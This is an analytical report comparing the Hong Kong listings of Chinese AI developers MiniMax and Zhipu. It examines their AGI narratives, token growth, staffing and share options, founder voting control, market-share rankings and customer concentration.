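MiniMax expects young people to be the first to adopt AI companions. It reports that tens of millions of young users worldwide already create and talk to personalised AI characters, and writes that the new generation is "naturally inclined to interact with AI companions". It also predicts that as people's material needs are met, entertainment products will appeal to their emotional and psychological needs, and it describes this as a long-term market.

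The industry section cites no survey or study of young people to back up the phrase "naturally inclined", but the user figures give it some support. Talkie/Xingye averaged 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and users spent more than 70 minutes a day on the apps. New users fell by only 7% from the same period of 2024, although MiniMax cut its selling costs by 40% over the year as a whole, so demand does not seem to depend mainly on advertising.

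Only 1.4 million people paid for Talkie/Xingye in those nine months, spending about US$5 each on average, and about 60% of the product's revenue came from advertising. These figures are decent evidence that many people enjoy talking to AI characters. Investors can learn much less from them about whether everyone will want one, since the figures leave out the people who don't.

### Whether MiniMax prefers multimodality to language models

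ChinaTalk interpreted the sentence about human interaction as an argument that the pursuit of machine intelligence "should focus on multimodality instead of LLMs". The focus on multimodality is a fair reading, but "instead of LLMs" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the filing.

In the original sentence, MiniMax also calls itself one of the few developers committed to multimodal models "from day one". It is comparing itself with companies that make only text models, not suggesting that text models are a mistake. It describes its own M series, the "flagship family of large language models", before its video and speech models.

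MiniMax built its text models first. Its *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure* dates the first one, abab1, to April 2022, the first speech model to November 2023 and the first video model to August 2024. "From day one" may still be true of the research, because the company says it began working on several kinds of data in 2022, but customers got the speech and video models later. The board includes one executive director who leads research on language models and another who leads research on visual models, according to MiniMax's *Directors and Senior Management*.

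MiniMax has not always distinguished LLMs from models for other modalities. On its website in December 2024, it called itself a pioneer of LLMs in Asia and said that it developed "proprietary LLMs across various modalities", including speech. By the time of the prospectus, it was calling itself a "foundation model company". The new label is more accurate for a business that sells video models, but it makes language models sound less central than they were.

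Even MiniMax's companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, depend on language models. The company's *Annual Report 2025* names M2-her, which MiniMax counts among its large language models, as the model behind both apps. A language model generates what a character says, while voices and pictures make the character more lifelike.

### The growth of the M2 models

The same annual report gives the best evidence of how important text models became. MiniMax released M2, a model for coding and agents, in October 2025, followed by M2.1 and, in February 2026, M2.5. Average daily token use of the M2 text models in February 2026 was more than six times the December 2025 level. Use through Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, grew more than tenfold.

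This is remarkable growth for two months, but MiniMax gives only the multiples in its review, not the number of tokens. Agents consume far more tokens than chatbots because they work through many steps and reread their earlier work, so token use can rise much faster than the number of customers. Low prices also encourage heavy use. MiniMax advertises that an M2.5 agent producing 100 tokens a second costs US$1 an hour to run. It then says that US$10,000 would pay for four agents for a year, but at that price they would cost about US$35,000. The US$10,000 figure implies a price of about 29 cents an hour, perhaps for a slower version of the model.

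MiniMax's sales from its Open Platform, where developers and businesses pay to use its models, and from other enterprise services still rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, to US$73.9 million, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. That was 63.4% of the company's revenue, up from 30.3% a year earlier. Revenue from consumer products also doubled, to US$42.6 million, but fell from most of the total to little more than a third. Some of the platform revenue comes from speech and video models, so not all of the increase is due to M2.

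### Whether the definitions follow the products

More broadly, ChinaTalk claims that companies have an incentive to describe the future of AI in ways that suit their current product strategy, and that both prospectuses do this. The table compares each company's account with what it sold.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks | AI that performs the full range of human intellectual tasks |
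| Steps towards it | Its own five stages, ending in consciousness | OpenAI's five levels |
| Emphasis | LLMs | Text, speech, images and video together |
| Main business in 2025 | Models installed for companies and public bodies | Consumer apps |

Each company's preferred route to AGI suits its products, but their goals hardly differ. Even the routes overlap more than the companies' language suggests. Zhipu makes image, video and speech models, and each company planned to spend about 70% of the money from its listing on developing models.

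MiniMax's filing also does not fit ChinaTalk's argument neatly, because the company saw the biggest opportunity outside its best-selling products. It ranked productivity as the largest segment of the market, ahead of entertainment, and expected agents to create trillions of dollars of economic value. It also predicted that agents would work as AI researchers and develop new agents better than themselves. At the time, its agent app brought in only 1.4% of revenue. ChinaTalk's argument still works if "product strategy" includes what a company hopes to sell next. Investors buy shares for future revenue, so a company has most reason to be optimistic about that revenue.

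The opposite reading is that the founders' beliefs about AI came first and shaped their choice of products. Turing Post traces Yan's conviction to a 2014 internship at Baidu, where he saw speech recognition improve steadily with more data and computing power, and to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. He was already talking about AGI when he first looked for investors, some of whom dismissed him. MiniMax released its first text model 14 months before it launched Talkie. Zhipu similarly says it has wanted to make machines think like humans since 2019, long before it had a large business selling models.

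Most of this evidence comes from the founders' later recollections, and people tend to remember their past as leading up to what they do now. Yan's early pitch also included consumer products, so it doesn't show that a belief about AGI came before any commercial plan. The date of the first text model is more reliable evidence, but it shows only that MiniMax began with research, as any company building its own models would have to.

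The founders' backgrounds may explain as much as either theory. Yan spent more than six years at SenseTime, which specialises in computer vision, and several early colleagues came from there too. Zhipu came out of a university laboratory that worked on language and knowledge. Each team was likely to think its own speciality mattered for general intelligence and to build products that used it, so its beliefs and products would match without either having caused the other.

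What happened in 2026 favours ChinaTalk somewhat. As coding and agents became more important to both companies, their accounts of the future became more alike. MiniMax announced that it would turn from a foundation-model company into a "platform company for the AI era", and gave a formula for the value of such a company:

AI Platform Company's Value = Intelligence Density × Token Throughput

This is nearly identical to the formula for AGI's commercial value that Zhipu published in the same month, and neither formula mentions consciousness, companionship or multimodality. Both companies had started to earn much more from selling tokens to programmers, so the formulas match what they were selling. But the formulas would look the same if both companies had simply learned from their customers which kind of AI was most useful.

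## Research staff, working culture and who controls each company

Zhipu and MiniMax each had fewer than 1,000 employees when they listed, and about three-quarters of them worked in research. The table's figures for mid-2025 and September 2025 come from the prospectuses. The year-end figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) and the annual report MiniMax published in April 2026.

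| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff before listing | 657 at 30 June 2025, about 74% of employees | Nearly three-quarters of about 385 employees at 30 September 2025 |
| All employees at 31 December 2025 | 937 | 415 |
| Age | 38% under 30, 91% under 40 | Average of 29 |
| Research spending in 2025 | RMB3.18 billion | US$252.8 million |
| Revenue per employee in 2025 | About RMB770,000 (just under US$110,000) | About US$190,000 |

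MiniMax earns more per employee partly because it sells apps, which can gain users without the company hiring more people. Zhipu has to send people to install and maintain models on customers' computers, and these workers' wages were the largest item in its cost of revenue in the first half of 2025.

### Zhipu's links to Tsinghua

Zhipu describes itself in the prospectus summary as "at the core, a company of data scientists and engineers." It grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory whose work it set out to commercialise. Li Juanzi, who like Tang Jie is a professor from the group, sits on the board.

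Zhipu counts its "deep academic roots" among its main strengths. It runs joint laboratories and research groups with universities and institutes, including Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Tianjin and Yanshan universities and the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy. It also pays for AI scholarships through university foundations. These links give Zhipu early access to new research and a chance to meet good students before its competitors do. About half of its employees have a master's degree or a doctorate.

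The same links can make it harder to establish who owns an invention. Under Chinese patent law, an invention that someone makes as part of their job normally belongs to their employer, and a professor who also works for a company has two employers. To address this, Zhipu has its employees, and some of its consultants and advisers, sign agreements that what they develop in their work for Zhipu belongs to the company. It reported no material intellectual property disputes up to the time of the filing.

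The agreements also contain confidentiality and non-compete clauses. A non-compete clause stops someone from joining or starting a rival for a period after they leave. Chinese law limits this period to two years and requires the former employer to pay compensation during it. The clause can delay a researcher's move to a competitor but can't prevent a resignation.

Zhipu's stated values are "ThinkBig, DeliverSolid, ScaleStable", which almost any technology company could adopt. Its incentives are more informative about what it is like to work there. Zhipu rewards employees for patents and gives inventors priority for promotion, which suits a company with academic origins. In 2025 it also introduced a special incentive policy that covers cost-cutting and new revenue alongside technical breakthroughs. It spent more than four times its revenue on research that year, so it had good reason to want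 lower costs and more revenue.

### MiniMax's small, young organisation

MiniMax has four senior managers, all of them executive directors. According to *Directors and Senior Management*, their average age was 32 at the time of the filing. Yan Junjie, then 36, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. Yun Yeyi, then 31, oversees products and sales. The other two lead research on language models and visual models.

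Researchers can rise quickly at MiniMax. Zhao Pengyu, the head of language-model research, joined as a researcher in August 2023 after three years at a streaming technology company, and became a director in June 2025. He was 29 when the company filed.

MiniMax is very flat at the top, with apparently nobody between the two research leaders and the chief executive, Yan. He can change the direction of a model and tell the people building it the same day. He also has the technical background to judge their work, with about 200 academic papers and more than 30,000 citations. His research record makes the contrast between an academic Zhipu and a commercial MiniMax less sharp than it first appears.

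MiniMax calls itself an "AI-native" organisation, meaning that it builds its working methods around AI. It writes in its annual report that its "agent interns" support nearly 90% of employees, in software development, data analysis, operations, recruitment, and sales and marketing. In January 2026 it turned the internal tools into a product, the MiniMax Agent AI-native Workspace.

The 90% figure measures how many people use the agents, not how much work the agents do. An employee who asks an agent to summarise one document a week might count the same as an engineer who delegates most of their programming. MiniMax's small workforce could reflect heavy use of AI, but the company also needs fewer staff because it rents its computing from cloud providers and sells mostly online. Comparing how long similar projects took before and after MiniMax introduced the agents would be a better test. MiniMax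 also has a commercial reason to describe its office as a "testing ground", because it sells the same kind of agents to other companies.

### What the research money pays for

Zhipu's research spending looks enormous for 657 people, but most of it goes on computing. In the first half of 2025:

- Research and development cost RMB1,594.7 million.
- Computing fees made up RMB1,145.1 million of this, or 72%.
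- The remaining RMB449.6 million comes to about RMB0.68 million per researcher for six months.

Doubling the last figure to nearly RMB1.4 million would not give the average salary, because the RMB449.6 million covers every research cost other than computing fees. It can include depreciation on equipment that Zhipu owns and outside services such as data cleaning and model evaluation. The part that goes to staff includes the employer's social insurance contributions. Also, the 657 researchers were counted on one day, while the spending covers six months in which the team may have changed size.

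Share-based pay distorts the figure most. Zhipu recorded RMB158.9 million of it across the whole company in those six months, up from RMB4.2 million a year earlier. This is an accounting estimate of the value of shares and options granted to staff, and Zhipu does not expect to pay it in cash. If all of it had gone to researchers, subtracting it would leave about RMB0.44 million per researcher. Some of it probably went to managers and sales staff, so the true effect is smaller.

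MiniMax reports total staff pay but does not separate out researchers, so average pay can only be calculated for all employees. Staff pay in 2025 was US$84.3 million, including US$24.0 million of share-based pay. That is about US$203,000 for each of the 415 employees at the end of the year, or about US$145,000 without share-based pay.

This figure is closer to actual pay than Zhipu's because it leaves out equipment and outside services, but it still averages very unequal amounts. MiniMax expected its directors to receive about US$6 million for the year. The non-directors among its five highest-paid people received US$4.7 million in the first nine months, about twice what all the directors together received in that period. MiniMax does not give their names or jobs. They may well be researchers it was trying to keep, though a large grant of options to one or two people could also explain the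 figure.

MiniMax spent US$252.8 million on research in 2025. Its total staff pay, for researchers and everyone else, was only a third of that, so at least two-thirds of the research spending went on other things, mainly cloud computing. At both companies, hiring another researcher costs much less than giving that researcher enough computing power to train a large model.

### Options as a reason to stay

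An option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. This right usually vests, or is earned gradually, over several years, and an employee who leaves loses whatever has not vested. Options are therefore a form of pay that also encourages employees to stay.

MiniMax had granted options over 20.9 million shares to 392 people by the time it listed. It had 415 employees at the end of 2025, so most of the staff probably hold options, although a few of the holders are outside service providers. Holders pay at most US$0.80 a share to exercise their options, while investors in the listing paid HK$165, or about US$21. At the listing price, the options held by Zhou Yucong, the head of visual-model research, were worth around US$21 million, and Zhao's were worth around US$12 million. The 389 holders who are not directors had options worth about US$0.8 million each on average,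 though individual amounts may differ widely.

These sums are much larger than the annual pay figures, and most employees' options vest over several years, so existing staff have a strong financial reason to stay at least until their options have vested. MiniMax has a harder time offering new employees the same deal. Under its post-listing share plan, an option's exercise price can't be below the market price when the company grants it, so the option is worth something only if the shares rise further. MiniMax can still give people shares outright at a price the board chooses. It had made no grants under the new plan by April 2026.

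MiniMax also set aside a quarter of the money from its listing for "talent", with 20% for people who develop models and 5% for people who develop products. That is about HK$1.3 billion to spend by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over five years, it would be around US$34 million a year, or 40% of the company's 2025 pay bill. Zhipu made attracting and retaining "the best minds" one of its three strategies, but its plan for the proceeds has no separate item for staff. Presumably some of the 70% it allocated to model research will go on salaries.

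### How Zhipu's founders vote

Zhipu's chairman is Liu Debing and its chief executive is Zhang Peng, according to the list of directors on the financial data site etnet. Tang is not on the board. His influence comes from his scientific role and a concert party agreement, a contract in which shareholders agree to vote together.

The parties to the agreement include Liu, Tang, Zhang Peng, Li Juanzi and entities that hold shares. Together they held 33.03% of Zhipu before the listing. The agreement lets several people with smaller stakes act as one large shareholder, but it gives the founders no extra votes because each share has one vote.

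Zhipu had 402.8 million shares before the listing and issued 37.4 million more, which reduced the founders' stake to about 30.2% if they neither bought nor sold shares. The total of 440.2 million matches the share capital that Knowledge Atlas Technology reported to the exchange for January 2026.

The founders' 30.2% is enough to block many major decisions but not to pass them alone. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting to change the articles of association, increase the company's capital, merge or dissolve. The founders can block such a decision on their own if holders of less than about 91% of the shares vote, which is likely at most meetings. Ordinary decisions, such as electing directors, need more than half of the votes cast. The founders could win these alone only if turnout fell below about 60%, and would otherwise need support from some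 of the other investors.

Hong Kong's listing rules treat a group with 30% or more of the votes as controlling shareholders. After the listing, Zhipu's founders would drop below that level if the company issued about 3.3 million more shares. In September 2026, Zhipu raised HK$15.7 billion by selling new shares. It must have sold more than 3.3 million unless the price was above HK$4,800 a share, more than 40 times the listing price. The founders have probably fallen below 30%, then, unless they bought shares themselves. They would still be by far the most important group if the other shareholdings are scattered, but another investor could now challenge them more easily than at MiniMax.

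### Yan Junjie's control of MiniMax

MiniMax has weighted voting rights, which means that some shares carry more votes than others. Class A shares, the kind investors can buy on the exchange, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and only Yan and Yun hold them through their companies and trusts. MiniMax gave these figures in April 2026:

| | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
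| Yan Junjie | 25.22% | 71.49% |
| Yun Yeyi | 3.45% | 7.07% |
| Everyone else | 71.33% | 21.44% |

The technology group Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder with a representative on the board, owns about 12.6% of the company but has only 3.8% of the votes. The other non-executive director who is not independent is Liu Wei, president of the game developer miHoYo.

Yan alone can pass any ordinary resolution on which all shareholders may vote with their full rights. For example, he can choose most of the directors or approve a plan to issue shares, even if every other shareholder disagrees. MiniMax says the structure lets the company benefit from his "continuing vision and leadership", but also warns that his interests may not always match those of the other shareholders.

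The exchange limits this power on certain "reserved matters", where each share has one vote regardless of its class. These include changing the company's constitution, appointing or removing independent directors and auditors, and winding the company up voluntarily. Yan can't decide these matters alone, but his 25.22% of the votes is just enough to block a change to the constitution, which needs three-quarters. He could no longer be sure of blocking one if MiniMax issued more than about 2.8 million new shares and he bought none.

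Hong Kong's Corporate Governance Code also expects companies to have different people as chairman and chief executive. The chairman leads the board, which supervises the chief executive. A company can combine the roles if it explains why. MiniMax, where Yan holds both, argues that this gives it consistent leadership and lets it decide quickly. That is a reasonable argument for a young company in a fast-moving field. But the board's assurance that the arrangement will not impair the balance of power is weak, because Yan also controls most of the votes.

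On paper, the five non-executive directors could outvote the four executives and dismiss Yan as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the two non-executives who are not independent. The three independent directors are the better safeguard because he can't use his extra votes to remove them. They also make up the committee that checks whether MiniMax is run for all its shareholders. Yan sits on the committee that recommends pay and Yun on the one that nominates directors, though independent directors are a majority on both.

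Zhipu's founders have to persuade other shareholders, while Yan usually doesn't. Investors who trust Yan's judgement may see his control as protection against pressure to give up expensive research for quick profits, but if they come to doubt it, they can do little except sell.

### What happens if key people leave

Zhipu lists "risks relating to our R&D team and our senior management" among its major risks. It depends heavily on a few scientists with a shared background. However, it has divided the most senior jobs among several people, and the founders' agreement covers more than one of them, so losing one founder would hurt the company but might not change who controls it.

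MiniMax is more exposed to the loss of a single person. Yan's class B shares lose their extra votes if he dies, leaves the board, or the exchange considers him unable to serve as a director. If that happened and Yun kept her class B shares, Yan's current stake would carry about 21% of the votes and Yun would have about 20%. MiniMax would lose its chairman, chief executive, chief technology officer and controlling shareholder at once, and nobody would have a majority of the votes.

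Despite this, MiniMax does not include the loss of key people among the five principal risks in its annual report, which cover financial losses, competition, copyright claims, misuse of its models and the cost of research. An annual report needs only a short list, so the omission does not mean that MiniMax thinks the danger is small. But investors who read only that list would miss one of the company's more unusual weaknesses.

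Yan and the other three executives may not sell their shares until 8 January 2027, a year after the listing, but this does not oblige them to keep working at the company. Their contracts run for three years, and either side can end them with two months' notice.

### What the staff figures show about departures

Press reports in 2025 described staff cuts and senior departures at Zhipu. The company's own figures confirm that many people left but are inconsistent about how many.

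Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* gives 445 departures in 2025 and a turnover rate of 28.64%. These figures are inconsistent, because 28.64% of its 937 employees is about 268 people. The report also gives turnover rates by age, education and region. Multiplying each rate by the year-end number of employees in that category produces whole numbers that add up to 285 for each of the three breakdowns. The best estimate is therefore that 285 permanent employees left, or 30% of the year-end workforce. The figure of 445 may include interns or temporary staff, but Zhipu does not explain it.

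| Group | Left in 2025 | Employees at year-end | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree or higher | 108 | 465 | 23% |
| Bachelor's degree | 171 | 425 | 40% |
| Under 30 | 72 | 353 | 20% |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 172 | 500 | 34% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 38 | 77 | 49% |
| North China, including Beijing | 219 | 783 | 28% |
| South China | 26 | 38 | 68% |

People with advanced degrees were much less likely to leave. Researchers tend to have such degrees, which suggests that Zhipu retained its researchers better than its other staff. The high departure rate in South China would fit cuts to regional sales or installation teams, but Zhipu had so few employees there that a single office closure could explain it. Zhipu does not separate dismissals from resignations, so these figures don't prove that it made large cuts.

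In a footnote, Zhipu writes that the number of permanent staff "stood at 1,094" during the year, without giving a date. If that was the number in early 2025, the workforce shrank by almost a fifth to just under 900 at the end of June, then grew to 937 in December. This would match the reports of cuts, but the footnote is too vague to confirm them. Zhipu had said in its prospectus that it was simplifying workflows to control costs, and it had assumed that staff numbers would not rise much when estimating how long its cash would last.

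The evidence of senior departures is clearer. Zhipu carried out four exit audits of departing senior managers in 2025. In these audits, the company reviews a manager's performance, major projects and team management before the handover is complete. Zhipu had only four senior managers at the end of the year. It may define "senior manager" more broadly for audits than for its headcount, but this was still a lot of senior turnover in the months before a listing.

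In the same document, Zhipu describes staff satisfaction surveys, birthday celebrations, a "BeerTime" for relaxing and suggestion boxes in the toilets on every floor. These may make the office more pleasant, but the departure rate is better evidence of whether people want to stay. Zhipu's training figures also deserve caution. It reports 40 sessions with 37,480 attendances, which is exactly 40 times 937. It seems to have assumed that every employee attended every session, including those who joined in December and those who didn't need sales training.

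MiniMax employees other than the directors forfeited 2.5 million options in 2025, about 14% of those they held at the start of the year or received during it. People usually forfeit options because they leave before the options vest, so MiniMax probably lost a fair number of staff too. The forfeitures don't show how many people left, because one senior researcher may have held as many options as dozens of junior employees. MiniMax still grew from about 385 employees to 415 in the last three months of the year.

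## How each company describes its market and its rivals

Zhipu says it was China's second-largest developer of general-purpose large models in 2024, with 6.6% of the market by revenue. MiniMax says it was the world's tenth-largest foundation-model company that year, with 0.3%. Zhipu had higher revenue, about US$43 million to MiniMax's US$30.5 million, but it is missing from MiniMax's ranking, and MiniMax is missing from Zhipu's. Zhipu paid Frost & Sullivan for its market figures, and MiniMax paid China Insights Industry Consultancy (CIC). Each consultancy defined the market in a way that left out most of what its client's rival sells.

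### Zhipu's ranking within China

Zhipu divides sellers of LLMs in China into independent providers, which built their business around LLMs from early on, and non-independent providers, which added LLMs to an existing business. Zhipu is the only independent provider in its own list of the top five. It does not name the other four, but its notes give their founding years and stock exchanges.

| Rank | Clues in the filing | Likely company | 2024 revenue (RMB billion) | Share in the filing | Share of the whole RMB5.3 billion market |
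|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Founded 1999; Shenzhen | iFlytek | 0.44 | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| 2 | (named) | Zhipu | 0.31 | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 3 | Founded 1999; Hong Kong and New York | Alibaba | 0.30 | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 4 | Founded 2014; Hong Kong | SenseTime | 0.29 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | Founded 2000; Hong Kong and Nasdaq | Baidu | 0.22 | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Readers can distinguish the two rivals founded in 1999 by where their shares trade. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, trades in Shenzhen, while Alibaba trades in Hong Kong and New York. Zhipu also says in the industry section that the third-placed company is based in Hangzhou and the fourth works mainly in computer vision, which confirms that they are Alibaba and SenseTime.

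Zhipu ranked second with revenue of RMB312.4 million, only about 4% more than Alibaba. Groups like Alibaba do not usually report LLM revenue separately, so Frost & Sullivan probably had to estimate Alibaba's figure, and a small error could change the order. Zhipu's first place among independent providers is more certain, because no other independent company earned enough to reach the top five.

The five companies together have a third of the market. No other company can have more than Baidu's 4.7%, so at least 15 other sellers must share the rest. ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek are all outside the top five. The ranking is by revenue, which is a poor guide to use. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, for example, passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

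### Which market the 6.6% refers to

Zhipu puts the 2024 Chinese LLM market at RMB5.3 billion, of which institutions spent RMB4.7 billion and individuals RMB0.6 billion. Its revenue was 5.9% of the total but 6.6% of institutional spending. The other four shares in the table also match the institutional figure, allowing for rounding, so that must be the denominator. Zhipu doesn't explain this in the table's title or notes in the summary, and a reader who has just seen the RMB5.3 billion figure would naturally assume the shares refer to it.

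The RMB312.4 million is also Zhipu's entire revenue, including any from individual users. Zhipu sells mostly to institutions, so excluding that revenue would probably lower its share only slightly, but its lead over Alibaba is so small that it might lose second place.

Zhipu's own figures also show that it had been losing market share. It highlights annual revenue growth of more than 130% between 2022 and 2024, but the enterprise market, as measured by Frost & Sullivan, grew by 261% a year over those years. That implies a market of about RMB360 million in 2022, of which Zhipu's revenue was about 16%. Its share fell to roughly 6% in 2023 and then recovered a little. An early company usually loses share as others enter the market, so the decline isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, but the 2024 ranking alone doesn't show that it happened.

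Another consultancy, IDC, had ranked the sellers differently a year earlier. Shen reported in *Baidu, SenseTime lead China's market for business-focused large language models, says IDC* that Baidu led in 2023 with 19.9% of the market and RMB350 million in revenue, and that SenseTime and Zhipu were the other big providers. The two consultancies probably define LLM revenue differently, because otherwise Baidu would have lost more than a third of its LLM revenue in a year when the market more than doubled.

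### MiniMax's ranking in the world

CIC counts "model-based" revenue, which comes mainly from apps and cloud access to models. It excludes models that a supplier customises and installs on a customer's premises. On-premise deployment brought in 84.5% of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, so only the remaining US$7 million or so would count in MiniMax's ranking. MiniMax would also look small on Zhipu's measure, the Chinese enterprise market. Its sales to developers and businesses worldwide were about RMB63 million, which would be 1.3% of that market even if every customer had been in China.

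MiniMax also hides its rivals' names, but describes each of them clearly enough to identify.

| Rank in 2024 | Likely company | Share of model-based revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | 30.1% |
| 2 | Google | 16.9% |
| 3 | Microsoft | 8.2% |
| 4 | Anthropic | 4.7% |
| 5 | Midjourney | 2.8% |
| 6 | Amazon | 1.8% |
| 7 | Meta | 0.7% |
| 8 | Alibaba | 0.5% |
| 9 to 13 | X, MiniMax, ElevenLabs, Baidu, Runway | 0.3% each |
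| 14 and 15 | Synthesia, iFlytek | 0.2% each |

MiniMax's revenue was 0.29% of CIC's US$10.7 billion market, so the share is correct. However, US$14.6 million of that revenue came from advertising in Talkie/Xingye. CIC says model-based revenue "primarily" includes subscriptions, cloud access and licensing, and does not mention advertising. Without the advertising revenue, MiniMax's share would be 0.15%, and it would probably drop out of the top ten. The word "primarily" allows advertising to be included, but CIC does not say whether it treated the other companies the same way.

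MiniMax also claims fourth place among "pureplay" companies, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney. Pureplay companies work only on foundation models, so the category is close to Zhipu's idea of an independent provider. X, which is just ahead of MiniMax in the full ranking, does not count as pureplay because CIC describes it as a social media company founded in 2006 that also has an LLM app. That app, Grok, came from xAI, a pureplay company that did not merge with X until 2025. If CIC had treated xAI separately, MiniMax might have been fifth.

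The two filings rank the Chinese companies differently. iFlytek is well ahead of Alibaba and Baidu in Zhipu's table but behind both in MiniMax's, where its 0.2% share is worth only about RMB150 million. This is probably because iFlytek, like Zhipu, does a lot of work on customers' premises.

CIC's ranking again omits ByteDance, although MiniMax elsewhere names it as the maker of the top-ranked video model. The ranking also omits companies that build apps on other people's models, such as the maker of the code editor Cursor, because it covers only companies that develop their own.

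MiniMax compares itself with companies worldwide, which makes its market share look tiny but suits a company that wants investors to think of it alongside OpenAI. It calls its position "a remarkable achievement for a startup with relatively limited resources". Zhipu also compares its models with the best in the world, where GLM-4.5 came third on a group of 12 tests, but it compares its revenue only with companies in China.

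### The argument for an independent provider

Zhipu gives two reasons why a business might prefer an independent supplier to a technology giant. The giant may compete with the customer in another line of business, as Alibaba does with many retailers. Customers in some industries also do not want to come under a giant's influence, or appear to. Zhipu acknowledges that the giants have an advantage too, because they can promote LLMs to the enormous number of people who already use their other products.

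The first reason makes sense for a retailer or a bank, which might have to show a supplier its sales data or customer records. But it applies less to on-premise deployment, Zhipu's main business, because the data can stay on the customer's computers no matter who made the model. It also matters less to a city transport department, which does not compete with Alibaba.

The ranking gives the argument little support. The four non-independent companies in the top five together had 26.6% of the market, four times Zhipu's share, so many customers were willing to buy from them. They might have sold more if customers had trusted them fully, but Zhipu offers no survey or record of lost contracts to show this.

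Zhipu's industry section also forecasts a market that combines general-purpose models, "typically" from technology giants, with specialised models for industries such as healthcare and finance. Zhipu is an independent company whose main product is a general-purpose model, so its strategy depends on being an exception.

### Alibaba and Tencent as investors and rivals

"Independent" describes how a company started, not who owns it. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu, according to Bamboo Works' *Zhipu shifts IPO strategy amid management turmoil, stiff competition*. The delivery company Meituan and Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group also own shares. Alibaba is also MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, and it appears as a competitor in both companies' rankings.

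The China research institute MERICS noted in *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* that Alibaba had put billions of dollars into at least five leading AI start-ups while developing its own model, Qwen. Alibaba can therefore profit if one of these start-ups does well, even at Qwen's expense.

The arrangement is riskier for the start-ups. Alibaba can cut Qwen's prices to win customers from companies it partly owns. It also has a representative on MiniMax's board, who has a duty to act in MiniMax's interests but still learns about its plans. Alibaba's small shareholdings do not give it control of either company or access to their customers' data, so they don't refute Zhipu's argument for independence. They might still matter to a customer worried about appearing to join Alibaba's sphere of influence.

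Neither company discusses this conflict in its main risk factor on competition. There, Zhipu warns that rivals may have more money, stronger brands and better support from business partners, and MiniMax warns of competitors with more technical, financial and data resources.

### Zhipu's dependence on public-sector customers

Telecommunications companies and other public-sector customers provided 43% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue, according to ChinaTalk's breakdown. That figure probably covers the first half of 2025, in which case these customers provided about 36% of Zhipu's total revenue. The 36% is probably a minimum, since some of them may also use Zhipu's cloud service.

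State-owned companies in other industries would raise the figure further if Zhipu counts them as ordinary businesses. The consultancy Sinolytics names Zhipu in *Chinese AI* as one of two developers that have won contracts with many of the large companies owned by China's central government.

Zhipu's examples of public-sector work include a model that helps cities monitor bus traffic and estimate arrival times. Public-sector customers often want a system adapted to their own data and running on their own machines, which favours suppliers that will send engineers. They also tend to buy late in the year, when they have to use up their budgets, which may be why 90% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue in 2024 came in the second half. A delay of a few weeks in accepting a project can push its revenue into the next year.

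Zhipu's sales are also more concentrated than its count of "over 8,000 institutional customers" suggests. Its five largest customers provided 40% of revenue in the first half of 2025, down from 61.5% in 2023. The other customers provided about RMB115 million in that half, an average of roughly RMB14,000 each.

Public bodies have also helped finance Zhipu. Bamboo Works reported that investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in RMB1.8 billion in March 2025. That was nearly six times Zhipu's 2024 revenue. State support makes Zhipu more secure at home, but it weakens any claim to foreign government customers that it is a neutral supplier.

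Zhipu is nevertheless trying to sell abroad, through national model projects in Southeast Asia. Such projects give a country a model that runs on local computers and that its own engineers can adapt. Zhipu's argument about independence then applies to countries as well as companies, since a government may not want its public services to rely on a foreign cloud.

Zhipu's on-premise revenue from Southeast Asia rose from RMB1.1 million in all of 2024 to RMB17.9 million in the first half of 2025, when it made up 9.4% of the company's total revenue. Zhipu combines Malaysia and Singapore in this figure and does not separate governments from private companies. It also records on-premise revenue all at once, when the customer accepts the work, so one or two contracts could explain most of the increase.

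### MiniMax's case for consumers and overseas users

MiniMax argues that people who use a model through an app or the cloud get every improvement immediately, without paying to upgrade, and can use more or less of it as their needs change. This lets MiniMax serve millions of people in many countries with one model, without sending anyone to a customer's office. It reports users in more than 200 countries and regions.

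The best evidence for selling abroad comes from Zhipu's filing, where Frost & Sullivan found that Chinese consumers were still reluctant to pay for LLMs and spent only RMB600 million (about US$83 million) on them in 2024. CIC put worldwide revenue from foundation-model apps at US$7.1 billion. The two figures do not cover exactly the same products, but the difference is large enough to give a Chinese company selling consumer apps an obvious reason to seek customers abroad.

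Some of those customers will pay for Hailuo AI. Its revenue rose from US$2.3 million in 2024 to US$17.5 million in the first nine months of 2025, when 311,000 paying users spent an average of US$56 each. That is more than ten times what the average paying user spent on Talkie/Xingye.

Although MiniMax sold to consumers, it still depended on large customers at first. One customer provided US$9.4 million in 2024, or 30.9% of revenue. This was more than all developers and businesses paid to use its models, and more than all consumers spent on subscriptions and purchases. The customer was therefore almost certainly an advertising intermediary that placed other companies' advertisements in Talkie/Xingye. In the first nine months of 2025, the largest customer's share of revenue fell to 14.7%.

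### Falling prices and fewer developers

Both companies warn that competition may force prices down. Zhipu expects "continued pricing pressures" and says customers might choose a competitor even if Zhipu's models were better and more cost-efficient. MiniMax says it may struggle to make its products stand out and to keep control over its prices.

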